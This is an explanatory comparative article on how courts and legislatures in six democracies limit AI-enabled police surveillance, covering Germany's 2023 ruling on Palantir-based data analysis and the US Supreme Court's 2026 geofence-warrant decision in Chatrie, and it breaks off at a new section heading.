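# Constitutional limits on AI-enabled state surveillance: judicial review, rights charters and parliamentary protection compared

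## The three constitutional structures and the four stages of AI surveillance

Constitutional limits on state surveillance are the rules and institutions by which a country's own law restrains officials who watch, identify and act on people. Police forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence for much of this work. Software matches faces to names, searches joined databases for suspects, and processes more messages than any staff could read, so a small number of officials can cover a whole population. Some writers fear that the same tools could serve an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation it would once have needed.

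Democracies differ in who can stop a government from using such tools. In some, a court can strike down the surveillance statute. In others, judges apply a list of rights but parliament has the final say, and in at least one country parliament provides most of the protection. Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Canada and Australia together cover all three structures, though several fit their category poorly.

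### Entrenched judicial review: Germany and the United States

Under entrenched judicial review, courts may set aside an ordinary statute that breaches a constitution which a simple majority cannot change. Germany has perhaps the fullest version. The basic rights in its constitution, the Basic Law, bind "the legislature, the executive and the judiciary as directly applicable law" (English text on Legislationline). Anyone who believes the state has violated one of these rights can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's *What is a constitutional complaint?*, it can declare a statute void, and it can reverse an unconstitutional decision and send the matter back to a competent court. It does not award damages or start prosecutions.

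The German parliament usually responds to an adverse ruling by redrafting the statute. Overriding the court's interpretation of the constitution would require an amendment passed by two-thirds of both chambers. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the "eternity clause", protects some principles, including human dignity, from amendment.

A majority that cannot overrule a court may still try to change its structure. Kathrin Hamenstädt explains in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that most rules on the court's structure were in an ordinary statute until late 2024. She recounts a scenario by Maximilian Steinbeis in which a new chancellor adds a third bench to the court and sends it every case against the government. In December 2024 the Bundestag, the lower house, moved the main rules into the Basic Law, with 600 of its 733 members in favour. The new text fixes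 the number of benches and makes the court's decisions binding on all other state bodies. The rule that judges need a two-thirds majority for election is still in the ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change.

Courts in the United States have refused to apply unconstitutional statutes since 1803. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Judges can order officials to stop a practice, exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully and, in narrower circumstances, award damages. A litigant must first show standing, the legal interest required for a court to hear the case. Congress can respond to a ruling by passing a statute that complies with it, or one that protects privacy more than the Constitution requires. Overriding the ruling takes a constitutional amendment, which in practice needs approval by two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters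 of the states.

### Statutory rights charters: the United Kingdom and New Zealand

A statutory rights charter is an ordinary statute that lists rights. Courts can use it to interpret laws, review officials' actions and declare that a law conflicts with a listed right, but they cannot annul a statute.

The British charter is the *Human Rights Act 1998*. Under section 3, judges must read legislation compatibly with the listed rights "so far as it is possible to do so". If that is not possible, a higher court may make a declaration of incompatibility under section 4. The statute remains valid and enforceable, and the declaration does not bind the parties to the case. However, the civil liberties group Liberty notes in *How the Human Rights Act works* that courts can strike down regulations that ministers make under a statute if the ministers could have drafted them to comply.

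British courts have more power over officials than over Acts of Parliament. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a listed right, unless a statute left it no choice or it was enforcing a statute that judges cannot interpret compatibly with that right. So if a police force buys a camera system on its own initiative, a judge can rule the deployment unlawful, but if Parliament has expressly required the system, the judge can only declare the statute incompatible with the right. Only someone who is or would be a victim of the act can sue, normally within a year.

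Parliament may then amend the statute, leave it unchanged, or stop parts of the charter from applying. It did the last of these in April 2024, when the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act excluded sections 2, 3 and 6 to 9 of the *Human Rights Act 1998* for the scheme to remove asylum seekers to Rwanda. Section 4 still applied, so judges could declare a conflict, but nobody had a duty to fix it.

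New Zealand's version has similar limits. Under section 4 of the *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990*, no court may hold an enactment invalid, or decline to apply it, merely because it is inconsistent with a listed right. Section 21 protects everyone against unreasonable search or seizure, and section 6 requires judges interpreting any law to prefer a reading that respects the listed rights.

New Zealand relies more on making politicians answer in public. When a bill appears inconsistent with the charter, the Attorney-General must tell the House of Representatives, and must do so on the day of introduction if it is a government bill. Since August 2022 the Attorney-General must also notify the House of any final declaration of inconsistency by the sixth sitting day. The responsible minister then ordinarily has six months to report the government's response, which may be to do nothing. According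 to Community Law's public guide, *limitations on the government your minimum rights*, a declaration is valuable because it draws public attention and puts some moral pressure on politicians.

### Canada's override

Canada is a mixed case. Its Charter of Rights and Freedoms is part of the constitution (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, 1982), and a statute that conflicts with it has no force to the extent of the conflict. Section 8 protects against unreasonable search or seizure. Courts can grant any remedy they consider "appropriate and just", and must exclude unlawfully obtained evidence if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute.

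Canada's Charter entrenches judicial review, but section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare in an ordinary statute that a law shall operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15. These sections include the protection against unreasonable searches, so a simple majority could shield a surveillance statute from it. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature may renew it. A House of Commons also lasts five years at most, except in war or insurrection, so an election ordinarily falls between one declaration and the next.

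On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) that Quebec had validly used this override to protect a ban on religious symbols for public servants. The legislature needs no pressing objective, earlier court ruling or other justification to use it, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026). It is less settled whether judges may still declare that a shielded law violates the Charter. CBA National Magazine counted a 4–3 majority for allowing such declarations. In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, Jesse Hartery (2026) doubts that this is a holding, because on his reading only one of the four judges directly addressed the question. The other three would have struck the law down on grounds the override does not cover.

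The court will hear an appeal on this point from Saskatchewan in March 2027. The province's Court of Appeal allowed such declarations in August 2025, as the law firm Langlois explains in *UR Pride case* (2026). If the Supreme Court agrees, a Canadian judge faced with an override will be in roughly the same position as a British judge under section 4.

### Parliamentary protection: Australia

Under parliamentary protection, rights depend on ordinary law and the legislature's own scrutiny, and courts have no general bill of rights to apply. Of the six countries, only Australia works this way at national level. *Australia is the only major democracy without a human rights act* (SBS News, June 2026) described the government as moving slowly towards such an act even if it had the votes. The government did not accept other countries' calls for one in its reply to a United Nations review, according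 to a Human Rights Watch statement republished by the Australian Herald. The same statement cites a parliamentary inquiry that found Australia's existing protections an inadequate "piecemeal approach".

Australian judges can hold officials to the terms of a statute, so a search without the warrant the statute requires is unlawful. If the statute plainly authorises the intrusion, there is usually no other right for a judge to weigh against it. When a court reads a power narrowly, Parliament can widen it by simple majority.

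Even Australia mixes the three structures. Under its written constitution, the High Court can strike down statutes that exceed federal power or unjustifiably burden political communication. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory also have rights charters, which apply to their police forces but not to federal agencies.

### Two courts outside the state

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, hears complaints from people who have exhausted the remedies in their own country. Surveillance complaints mostly rest on Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence. The state must show that an intrusion had a basis in law and was proportionate, meaning that it served a legitimate aim, was suitable and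 necessary, and did not harm rights more than its benefits justified. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot annul a national statute. The losing state must comply under the treaty, and a committee of the member governments supervises compliance. The Convention binds both Germany and the United Kingdom. In the UK, section 2 of the *Human Rights Act 1998* requires courts to take Strasbourg judgments into account. Parliament may lawfully ignore a British court's declaration of incompatibility, but the UK can still lose in Strasbourg.

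The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has final authority over the meaning of EU law. National judges send it questions, and its answers bind them. EU law takes precedence over national law, so any judge in a member state must set aside a statute that conflicts with it, and the Luxembourg court can itself annul EU legislation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, but it applies to member states only when they implement EU law, and governments have long argued that this excludes national security. The court's rulings bind Germany, and they bound the United Kingdom until the end of 2020. During that period, British judges could set aside an Act of Parliament on EU grounds but could only declare a conflict on human rights grounds. No outside court has comparable authority over surveillance law in the United States, Canada, New Zealand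 or Australia.

### Collection, linking, inference, action

State surveillance has four stages. Officials gather data (collection), join it to other data (linking), draw conclusions about people (inference) and use state power on them (action).

Suppose a woman joins a protest march. In the collection stage, a camera on a police van films the crowd and records her face. In the linking stage, software converts the face to a string of numbers and compares it with driving-licence photographs. A close match supplies a name, which leads to her address, car and phone number in other databases. In the inference stage, a program identifies her at two earlier marches, finds that her phone was often close to those of two people with convictions, and ranks her as a likely organiser. That ranking may be wrong, and it was in no database until the program produced it. In the action stage, an officer stops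 her on the way to the next march.

Some tools span several stages. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time, moves from collection to a prompt for action within seconds. Automated data analysis uses software to join separate police databases and search them for links, patterns or suspects, so it needs no new collection. Data retention, a legal duty on telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications for later state access, involves only collection.

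AI has cut costs most in the two middle stages. Cameras, phones and card payments had already made collection cheap, but someone still had to look at the results. A city with 1,000 cameras produces 24,000 hours of footage a day, enough to occupy 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Face matching removes most of that labour, and language models do the same for recorded calls and seized messages. Action remains expensive where it takes officers on a street, though a computer can stop a benefit payment or refuse entry at a border gate without an officer. Cheaper linking also leads to more mistakes. If a system wrongly flags one face in 1,000, scanning a march of 50,000 people produces about 50 false suspects.

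Older legal protections suit the collection stage best. The American, Canadian and New Zealand texts all refer to search and seizure, terms that fit an officer opening a door or a letter. Judges then have to decide whether combining data the police already hold is a new intrusion that needs its own justification. Legislators have two common safeguards. A threshold for interference sets out the facts that must exist before an authority may use a power, such as an identifiable danger. Prior authorisation requires approval from a judge or independent body before the power is used. Either can apply at any stage, and a strict rule about the camera does little to protect the woman at the march if no rule governs the search that identifies her.

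### Four results of a check

A court judgment or a parliamentary inquiry can leave a surveillance power in one of four conditions.

| Result | What changes | The camera at the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Officials lose the power and get no equivalent | Police cease to match faces at marches |
| Narrowed | The power reaches fewer people or less data, or officials must meet a real threshold or obtain approval | Police may look only for people wanted for serious violence, with a judge's consent |
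| Given a legal basis without real narrowing | A statute now authorises the practice, which continues much as before | A new act permits face matching "for policing purposes" |
| Left alone | Neither law nor practice changes | Police carry on |

The time to judge an outcome is after the legislative reply, the statute that a legislature passes to comply with a judgment, work around it or reverse it. A power that judges stop and a parliament restores six months later does not count as stopped. The hardest distinction is between narrowing a power and merely giving it a legal basis, since new statutes often add codes of practice and annual reports that change little for the people being filmed. A workable test is whether the police must now leave out anyone they would previously have included. A legal basis alone still has some value, because people can challenge a published power.

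### Difficulties of comparison

Six countries are too few to isolate the effect of a constitution. Australia is the only national example of parliamentary protection, so its peculiarities can be mistaken for features of that structure. Outside courts make the effects of the other two structures harder to isolate. When Britain changes a surveillance law after losing a case in Strasbourg, the change is partly due to a treaty. New Zealand has a similar charter but is not subject to such a court, so it may better show what a statutory charter achieves on its own.

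Threats and police cultures differ too. American agencies expanded their powers after the attacks of September 2001, while Germans remember two secret police forces, the Gestapo and the Stasi. That memory may explain both the strength of the German court and the caution of German legislators. If so, the court would get credit for restraint that the public would have demanded anyway. Comparing the same surveillance power across several countries reduces this problem but does not remove it.

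The public record is also incomplete, which can make checks look either more or less effective than they are. Programmes that stay secret never reach a court or a committee, so the known cases probably overstate how often checks work. But a ministry may also decide not to propose a power because its lawyers expect a court to annul it, and that success produces no judgment to count.

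## Annulling surveillance statutes: Germany's Constitutional Court and police data analysis

Police in several German states search their records with Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that joins separate databases and shows how the people, places and events in them connect. Hesse bought it first, in 2017, before any state legislature had authorised such a tool. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the statutes that Hesse and Hamburg had since passed to authorise such tools.

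### Complaining about a statute

Most constitutional complaints challenge a decision by an official or a lower court. A person can also challenge a statute within a year of its entry into force if it already and directly affects their own rights. Police powers would usually fail that condition because the statute affects nobody until an officer uses it. The court relaxes the condition for covert powers because people who never learn that officers searched their data have no decision to appeal. They need only show a plausible chance that the power will affect them. In 2023, six people won a ruling that Hamburg's police data analysis power was void, although the police had never used it.

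The right they relied on dates from the census judgment of 1983. West Germany had planned a census with a long questionnaire and meant to let local authorities correct their population registers from the answers. A boycott movement formed, and opponents went to the court, which suspended the census in April and gave judgment on 15 December. The Basic Law has no clause on personal data, so the judges derived a right to informational self-determination from its protections of the free development of personality (Article 2(1)) and human dignity (Article 1(1)). Under this right, people decide in principle whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used. A statute may restrict the right if it is clear and proportionate and specifies the purpose for which the state will use the data.

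The judges worried that people change their behaviour when they do not know what the authorities hold on them. Someone who expects officials to record their attendance at a demonstration may stay at home. Much of the objection was already to linking data. The judges held that, with computers, no data could be considered trivial, since a harmless detail can become revealing when combined with others. They let the census go ahead with changes (it took place in 1987) but annulled the provisions for passing answers on to the registers and other authorities.

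### What Hesse built, and why

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), Hesse ran Gotham under the name hessenDATA and gave it a statutory basis in June 2018. The platform automatically copied three police databases: law enforcement records, information held for future investigations, and the case management system, in which officers log everything from burglary complaints to traffic accidents. It also drew on phone records, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. By the hearing in December 2022, police were using the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it.

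The statute allowed analysis in "justified individual cases" on either of two grounds. Police could use it to avert a danger to certain legal interests, such as a person's life, which accounted for about 2,000 cases a year. They could also use it to prevent serious offences from a list in the Code of Criminal Procedure, which accounted for the other 12,000 and did not require any danger. Hamburg passed a nearly identical statute in December 2019.

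Hesse defended the tool by pointing to the murders by the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi cell whose crimes the police had failed to connect for years, partly because information did not flow between forces. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the case, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the states also argued that terrorism and organised crime now produce so much data, in so many formats, that officers cannot find the important items by ordinary searches, especially under time pressure. The court accepted this and held that the power served a legitimate aim, was suitable, and was necessary because no milder method would work as well. It then had to decide the last part of the proportionality test, whether the intrusion on rights outweighed the benefits.

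### Joining old data as a new intrusion

Hesse's statute covered only data that the police already held lawfully. The court gave two reasons why analysing that data was still a further interference with the rights of everyone whose data the police used.

The first concerns purpose. An authority may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests with little further justification. For any other purpose, the usual test is whether the constitution would allow the authority to collect the data afresh for that purpose by equally intrusive means. A stricter rule applies to data from bugged homes or hacked devices, which police may reuse only if there is at least an identifiable danger each time.

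The second reason is specific to software. Detectives have always combined facts from different files, but purpose-limitation rules developed when people did this work and could only do so much of it. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit. It can produce knowledge that no single file contained, including profiles of a person's movements, habits and relationships, and it can raise new suspicions. The court treated linking and inference as intrusions in their own right, which may be worse than the original collection and need their own justification.

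### From severity to threshold

In the court's analysis, the justification a police data analysis power needs depends on how severely it intrudes on rights. The legislature can limit the intrusion by excluding social media, biometric data or intelligence service files, admitting only data on suspects and their close contacts, setting deletion periods, or making officers add each file by hand. Severity also depends on the methods the statute allows. Checking a known name against several databases is a mild intrusion, while searching the whole pool for statistical oddities without starting from a known fact is a severe one, as is using software to rate how dangerous a person is.

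The severity then fixes the facts that police must have before they start.

| What the statute lets the software do | What the statute must demand |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion: broad data and open methods, detailed profiles, or a higher risk that police pursue uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious intrusion: the statute itself limits data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold where a particularly weighty interest is at stake |
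| No separate intrusion: nothing that officers could not find more slowly by hand, or a search for dangerous places only | Compliance with the rules on purpose |

An identifiable danger must rest on specific facts, not just general police experience. The facts must show what kind of incident is likely and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, known well enough for police to aim the measure mostly at them. A legislature can therefore authorise powerful data analysis only for rare occasions, and must limit the tool's power if police are to use it every day. The Hesse and Hamburg statutes came close to authorising powerful analysis for everyday use. No statute may let police run personal data through preventive analysis without any grounds.

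Both governments replied that the words "justified individual case" already restrained the police. Hesse's interior ministry said officers ran an analysis only after an offence, or a well-founded suspicion of one, and only if they expected similar offences to follow. The court noted that for some types of crime the police simply assumed more would follow. In any case, the statute did not include these conditions.

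### A witness in the files

In *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights group that organised the complaints, uses an accident witness to show who is at risk. Suppose a man in Kassel sees a van hit a cyclist and gives the officers his name, address and phone number. The report goes into the case management system, and the platform copies it. A year later he reports his car stolen, and the platform copies that report too.

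Detectives are meanwhile investigating a gang that blows up cash machines. The van's driver is the brother of one suspect, and the gang used the stolen car in a raid. Both of the man's reports are true and innocent. An open search links him to the gang in two ways, and a program that scores people could mark him as a likely accomplice. No officer reached that conclusion, and he will not be told of it when a team starts watching his flat. Hesse's police did not score people, but their statute allowed it.

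The old statute did little to keep someone named in an accident report out of a police search. The ministry told the judges that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, and that police routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable. The parties agreed that in practice nobody labelled records by origin. Under the court's standard, detectives could still run an analysis if they had facts indicating that known people would cause another explosion, since that would endanger lives. They could use the accident report only if it mattered for preventing that explosion, and they could not search the pooled data for unknown gangs.

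His protection is still incomplete, because a strict threshold makes searches rarer but does not remove his report from the platform. The court expressly left open whether a legislature that adopts the strict threshold must also limit the data and methods.

### Judging a power by its wording

Hamburg also argued that technology did not yet allow unlimited analysis and that its legislature had never wanted it. During drafting, Hamburg had replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to signal that the software would not use self-learning algorithms to assess people. The court found no real difference between the two terms. It held that severity depends on the interferences that are "legally possible" under the text, regardless of what the software can currently do or whether the authorities intend to use only part of what the text allows.

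If a broad statute does not mention AI, the court will treat it as permitting AI. The judges said such systems could refine their own profiles or create new ones, become harder to check as they learn, and discriminate in ways that officers cannot see. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might also manipulate the data or access it unnoticed. A legislature that wants police to use automated analysis before any identifiable danger exists must therefore ban self-learning systems in the statute itself, not just in internal police instructions.

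The rule matters because software changes faster than statutes. A supplier could add a language model to a police platform in a routine update, without any parliamentary vote. The German court reviews what a statute permits, so it has already assessed such an update if the statute's wording allows it. A court that looked only at current practice would need a new case after each update, and the people who would have to bring it would not know that anything had changed.

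The court did consider police practice when it chose a remedy. It left Hesse's provision in force temporarily, partly because the police had not used the more far-reaching powers it granted.

### The orders and the gaps

The court struck down Hamburg's preventive ground with immediate effect, since nothing suggested that the city's police needed it. It allowed Hesse's to remain in force, under conditions the court set, until the legislature replaced it or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, and reason to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. An officer had to justify each analysis in writing. Police also had to exclude data from bugged homes, hacked devices, phone surveillance, phone records, long-term observation, undercover officers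 and informants.

The danger-averting ground survived in both states because the only admissible complaint concerned the threshold for prevention. The court held that the complainants had not sufficiently shown a possible violation on any other point. It therefore did not decide whether the statutes had enough safeguards for self-learning systems, whether their rules on transparency and legal protection were adequate, or whether they respected the purposes of the original data collection. Much of the judgment's discussion of AI is guidance for future statutes.

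### The states legislate again

Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that both states revised their laws and that a wave of similar legislation followed elsewhere. Hesse amended its police act in 2023, but the GFF argues that the new version leaves essential rules to the police themselves. Its second complaint, lodged in June 2024, is still pending. The 2023 judgment allows a legislature to delegate technical detail if it sets the basic limits itself and the authorities publish the rest, so a ruling on the new complaint should clarify how much Hesse may leave to its police.

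North Rhine-Westphalia used Gotham under the name DAR. The GFF challenged the state's police law in October 2022, objecting among other things that it covered offences such as bribery of public officials and that people did not learn afterwards that police had analysed their data. The state amended the law extensively in late 2025. In February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint, which leaves the amended law in force without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. The police may still use the software. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, has objected that new legislation lets authorities train AI on personal data when anonymising it would take a lot of effort, according to heise's *NRW Data Protection Officer warns against data usage at any cost*.

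Bavaria's police used their version, VeRA, for at least a year without a legal basis, according to the GFF's *Black box Palantir*. Bavaria passed a statute only after data protection officials complained. In July 2025, the GFF and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, filed a complaint with the court on behalf of eight people, including a defence lawyer and members of a football supporters' group. They argue that Bavaria allows analysis before any danger exists and sets no clear limits on the software. That complaint is also pending.

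Baden-Württemberg also bought Palantir's software before amending its police law to allow its use. In March 2025 it signed a five-year contract worth about 25 million euros, with no exit clause, to secure a price that would otherwise have doubled (heise's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*). The state parliament took up the amendment that autumn. The interior ministry argued that there was currently no alternative and that the data would stay in German data centres under police control. Tobias Keber, the state's data protection commissioner, doubted that the draft met the Constitutional Court's 2023 requirements on uninvolved people, the scope of analysis and the use of AI.

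Hesse, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg each bought or used the software before passing the statute. Doing so puts pressure on a legislature to write a law that fits the product.

### Federal powers in 2026

The federal legislature is now giving the Federal Police tools that some state forces already use. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted for a new law on the force, which guards railway stations, airports and borders. The law permits live facial recognition there, as well as software that alerts officers when someone on camera seems to behave threateningly. Clara Bünger of the Left Party gave the example of a passenger angrily pacing the platform because of a late train, whom the system might mistake for a pickpocket (DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026)). The governing parties added the facial recognition clause days before the vote, too late for a public hearing on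 it.

The first vote on the law was flawed. The law needed 316 votes, a majority of all members, but fewer members than that were reportedly in the chamber (Biometric Update, *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*). The Bundestag voted again on 25 September and reached the required majority, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, consented (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026)). In the July debate, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, defended the law as a way to give officers up-to-date powers and technology (Dobrindt (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*).

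A separate package of three bills would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police search the internet for a person's face and run automated data analysis. The migration office could use face searches to identify asylum seekers. The bills had their first reading in July, when opponents handed over a petition with more than 167,000 signatures (Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). The interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September. Apart from the police representatives, nearly all of them wanted changes, and some wanted the bills dropped (Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). In early December 2026 the package was apparently still waiting for a final vote.

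At the hearing, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, praised the bills for wording that is open to new technology. Such wording means police do not need a new statute for each new tool. But under the 2023 rule it also makes a power more severe, because the court will assess every tool the words could cover. The legal scholar Markus Löffelmann told the committee that the data analysis provisions still needed basic work, and that data analysis was probably the most powerful instrument to come before the legislature in 25 years.

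### Approval in principle, or narrowing?

Bäuerle counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of German security authorities. In these, as in 2023, the court demanded corrections but did not reject the powers altogether. Even when it annulled the data retention statute in 2010, it accepted that retention could be lawful in principle. Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy described the result to DW as a "cat-and-mouse game", in which the interior ministry makes the smallest change that might satisfy the last judgment and a new dispute begins. On this view, governments can use the judgments as guides to drafting surveillance powers that the court will approve.

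The narrowing is real in some cases, though, and the clearest example predates Palantir. In October 2001 a local court ordered the registration offices, universities and colleges of North Rhine-Westphalia to give police data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983, in a search for hidden terrorists (Federal Constitutional Court (2006)). The Constitutional Court later allowed such searches only where there was a concrete threat to life, liberty or the existence of the state, so a general fear of attacks no longer justifies handing over a student's records (ICJ's *Germany constitutional court rules against trawling of databases*). The 2023 conditions for Hesse also leave people out, since they removed whole classes of data and applied to the legal ground used in 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases.

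It is much less clear whether the later statutes meet the constitutional standard. Hesse's interim conditions lapsed when the new law took effect, and the court said they did not bind the legislature. For now the Hessian and Bavarian powers have a legal basis, but whether it is narrow enough is disputed. Meanwhile, more authorities have such a power or want one. Some of this would have happened anyway, because several states were buying the software before the judgment or regardless of it. But hesitant legislatures also learned from the judgment that data analysis was permissible and roughly how to authorise it. The judgment seems to have limited what each police force may do with the tool, but also made it easier for more forces to have one.

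Markus Thiel, a law professor at the German Police University, told DW that police need these instruments and that they are unobjectionable if legislators draft the laws well. Legislators have a weak record of doing so. In 2024 the court found parts of the Federal Criminal Police Office Act incompatible with the Basic Law but kept them in force under conditions until July 2025, much as it had done in Hesse. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, which strengthens the services and is also meant to implement the court's requirements (Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026)).

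Delay favours the police because they can use contested powers until the court rules. Federal powers from 2008 stood for eight years before the court found some of them disproportionate in 2016, and Hesse's 2018 statute stood for nearly five years. The second Hesse complaint is already two and a half years old. If the police still use the platform as often as they did in 2022, they have run it in about 35,000 cases since the GFF filed that complaint.

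## Requiring a warrant: the Fourth Amendment and data held by companies in the United States

Germany's Constitutional Court annulled Hamburg's data analysis power before the police had used it. American judges, by contrast, usually ask whether something an officer has already done to a particular person was a "search". If there was no search or seizure, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict the police. A search generally requires a warrant, which is a form of prior authorisation. To issue one, a magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe with particularity what officers may search.

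### What counts as a search

For a long time, courts treated only physical intrusions as searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held in *Olmstead v. United States* that tapping telephone lines was not a search, because the agents had not entered anyone's property. The Court abandoned that rule in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device attached to the outside of a telephone booth. Courts still use the test from Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion in that case, under which police conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society is prepared to accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

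The court then limited the test for records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, since he had given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, police needed no warrant for records voluntarily given to a business. Congress added some protection by statute, for bank records in 1978 and for dialled numbers in 1986, but both statutes set a standard lower than probable cause.

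The doctrine dates from a time when most companies held only a few thin records on each customer. Phones now send companies far more, including a log of where their owners have been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records gave his approximate position 101 times a day on average. By five votes to four, the justices held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. They reasoned that the records reveal nearly everywhere a person goes and that police can look back in time at anyone, including people nobody suspected at the time. They also reasoned that people do not really choose to share the information, since a phone produces it simply by being on. The justices did not decide whether police could obtain records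 for a shorter period without a warrant.

### Two hours near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone beforehand, but police could not identify him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. Google was then logging the locations of the more than 500 million people who had switched on its Location History feature, about every two minutes and to within roughly 20 metres. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

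The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres and set out three steps. Google first gave police anonymous data on the 19 users inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. Police then picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Finally, police picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district straight after it. Officers had first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even so, the data for three of the nine showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

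Chatrie pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal over the location data, and he received a 141-month sentence (*SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment*, 2026). The trial judge had found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence anyway. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that there had been no search. The full court reheard the case and split 7–7 on that point.

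### The ruling of June 2026

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* because it logs about 720 positions a day and can show which floor of a building someone is on.

The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal little. Kagan replied that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer, and that police could draw the fence around a political rally. Whether the Fourth Amendment applies has also never depended on the quantity of information. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit also protects people very little if police can choose afterwards which two hours to look at.

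The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because users had to switch the feature on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted them to do so, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain how often or how precisely it would track them. She also wrote, more broadly, that people do not share private information with third parties just by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". That sentence could matter more than the holding, because nearly everything people do on a phone leaves data with some company.

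Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason. He would drop the *Katz* test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Because Chatrie could edit, export and delete the data, Gorsuch counted it among Chatrie's "effects", which the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. In his view, *Carpenter* rested on tracking that was long, comprehensive and unavoidable. He thought none of this was true of two hours of data from an optional feature, centred on a public place. He asked why location data should need a warrant when bank records, which can show a person's donations and medical visits, do not. He also asked which rule now covered Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The majority opinion does not settle this, so lower courts will have to. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable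 expectation of privacy, though she did not dispute *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito argued that the court should not have ruled, because its answer could not help Chatrie.

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid, leaving the Fourth Circuit to determine whether each step had probable cause and enough particularity. The Fourth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held at least the last two steps invalid because the police, not the magistrate, chose whose data to open. The day after the ruling, the Supreme Court sent two other geofence cases back to lower courts for reconsideration, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). It is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant,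 according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police may still act without a warrant in emergencies.

The ruling narrowed a power whose main use Google had already ended. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google could presumably move the data back, and other businesses still keep location data on their servers. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them.

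### Excluding evidence

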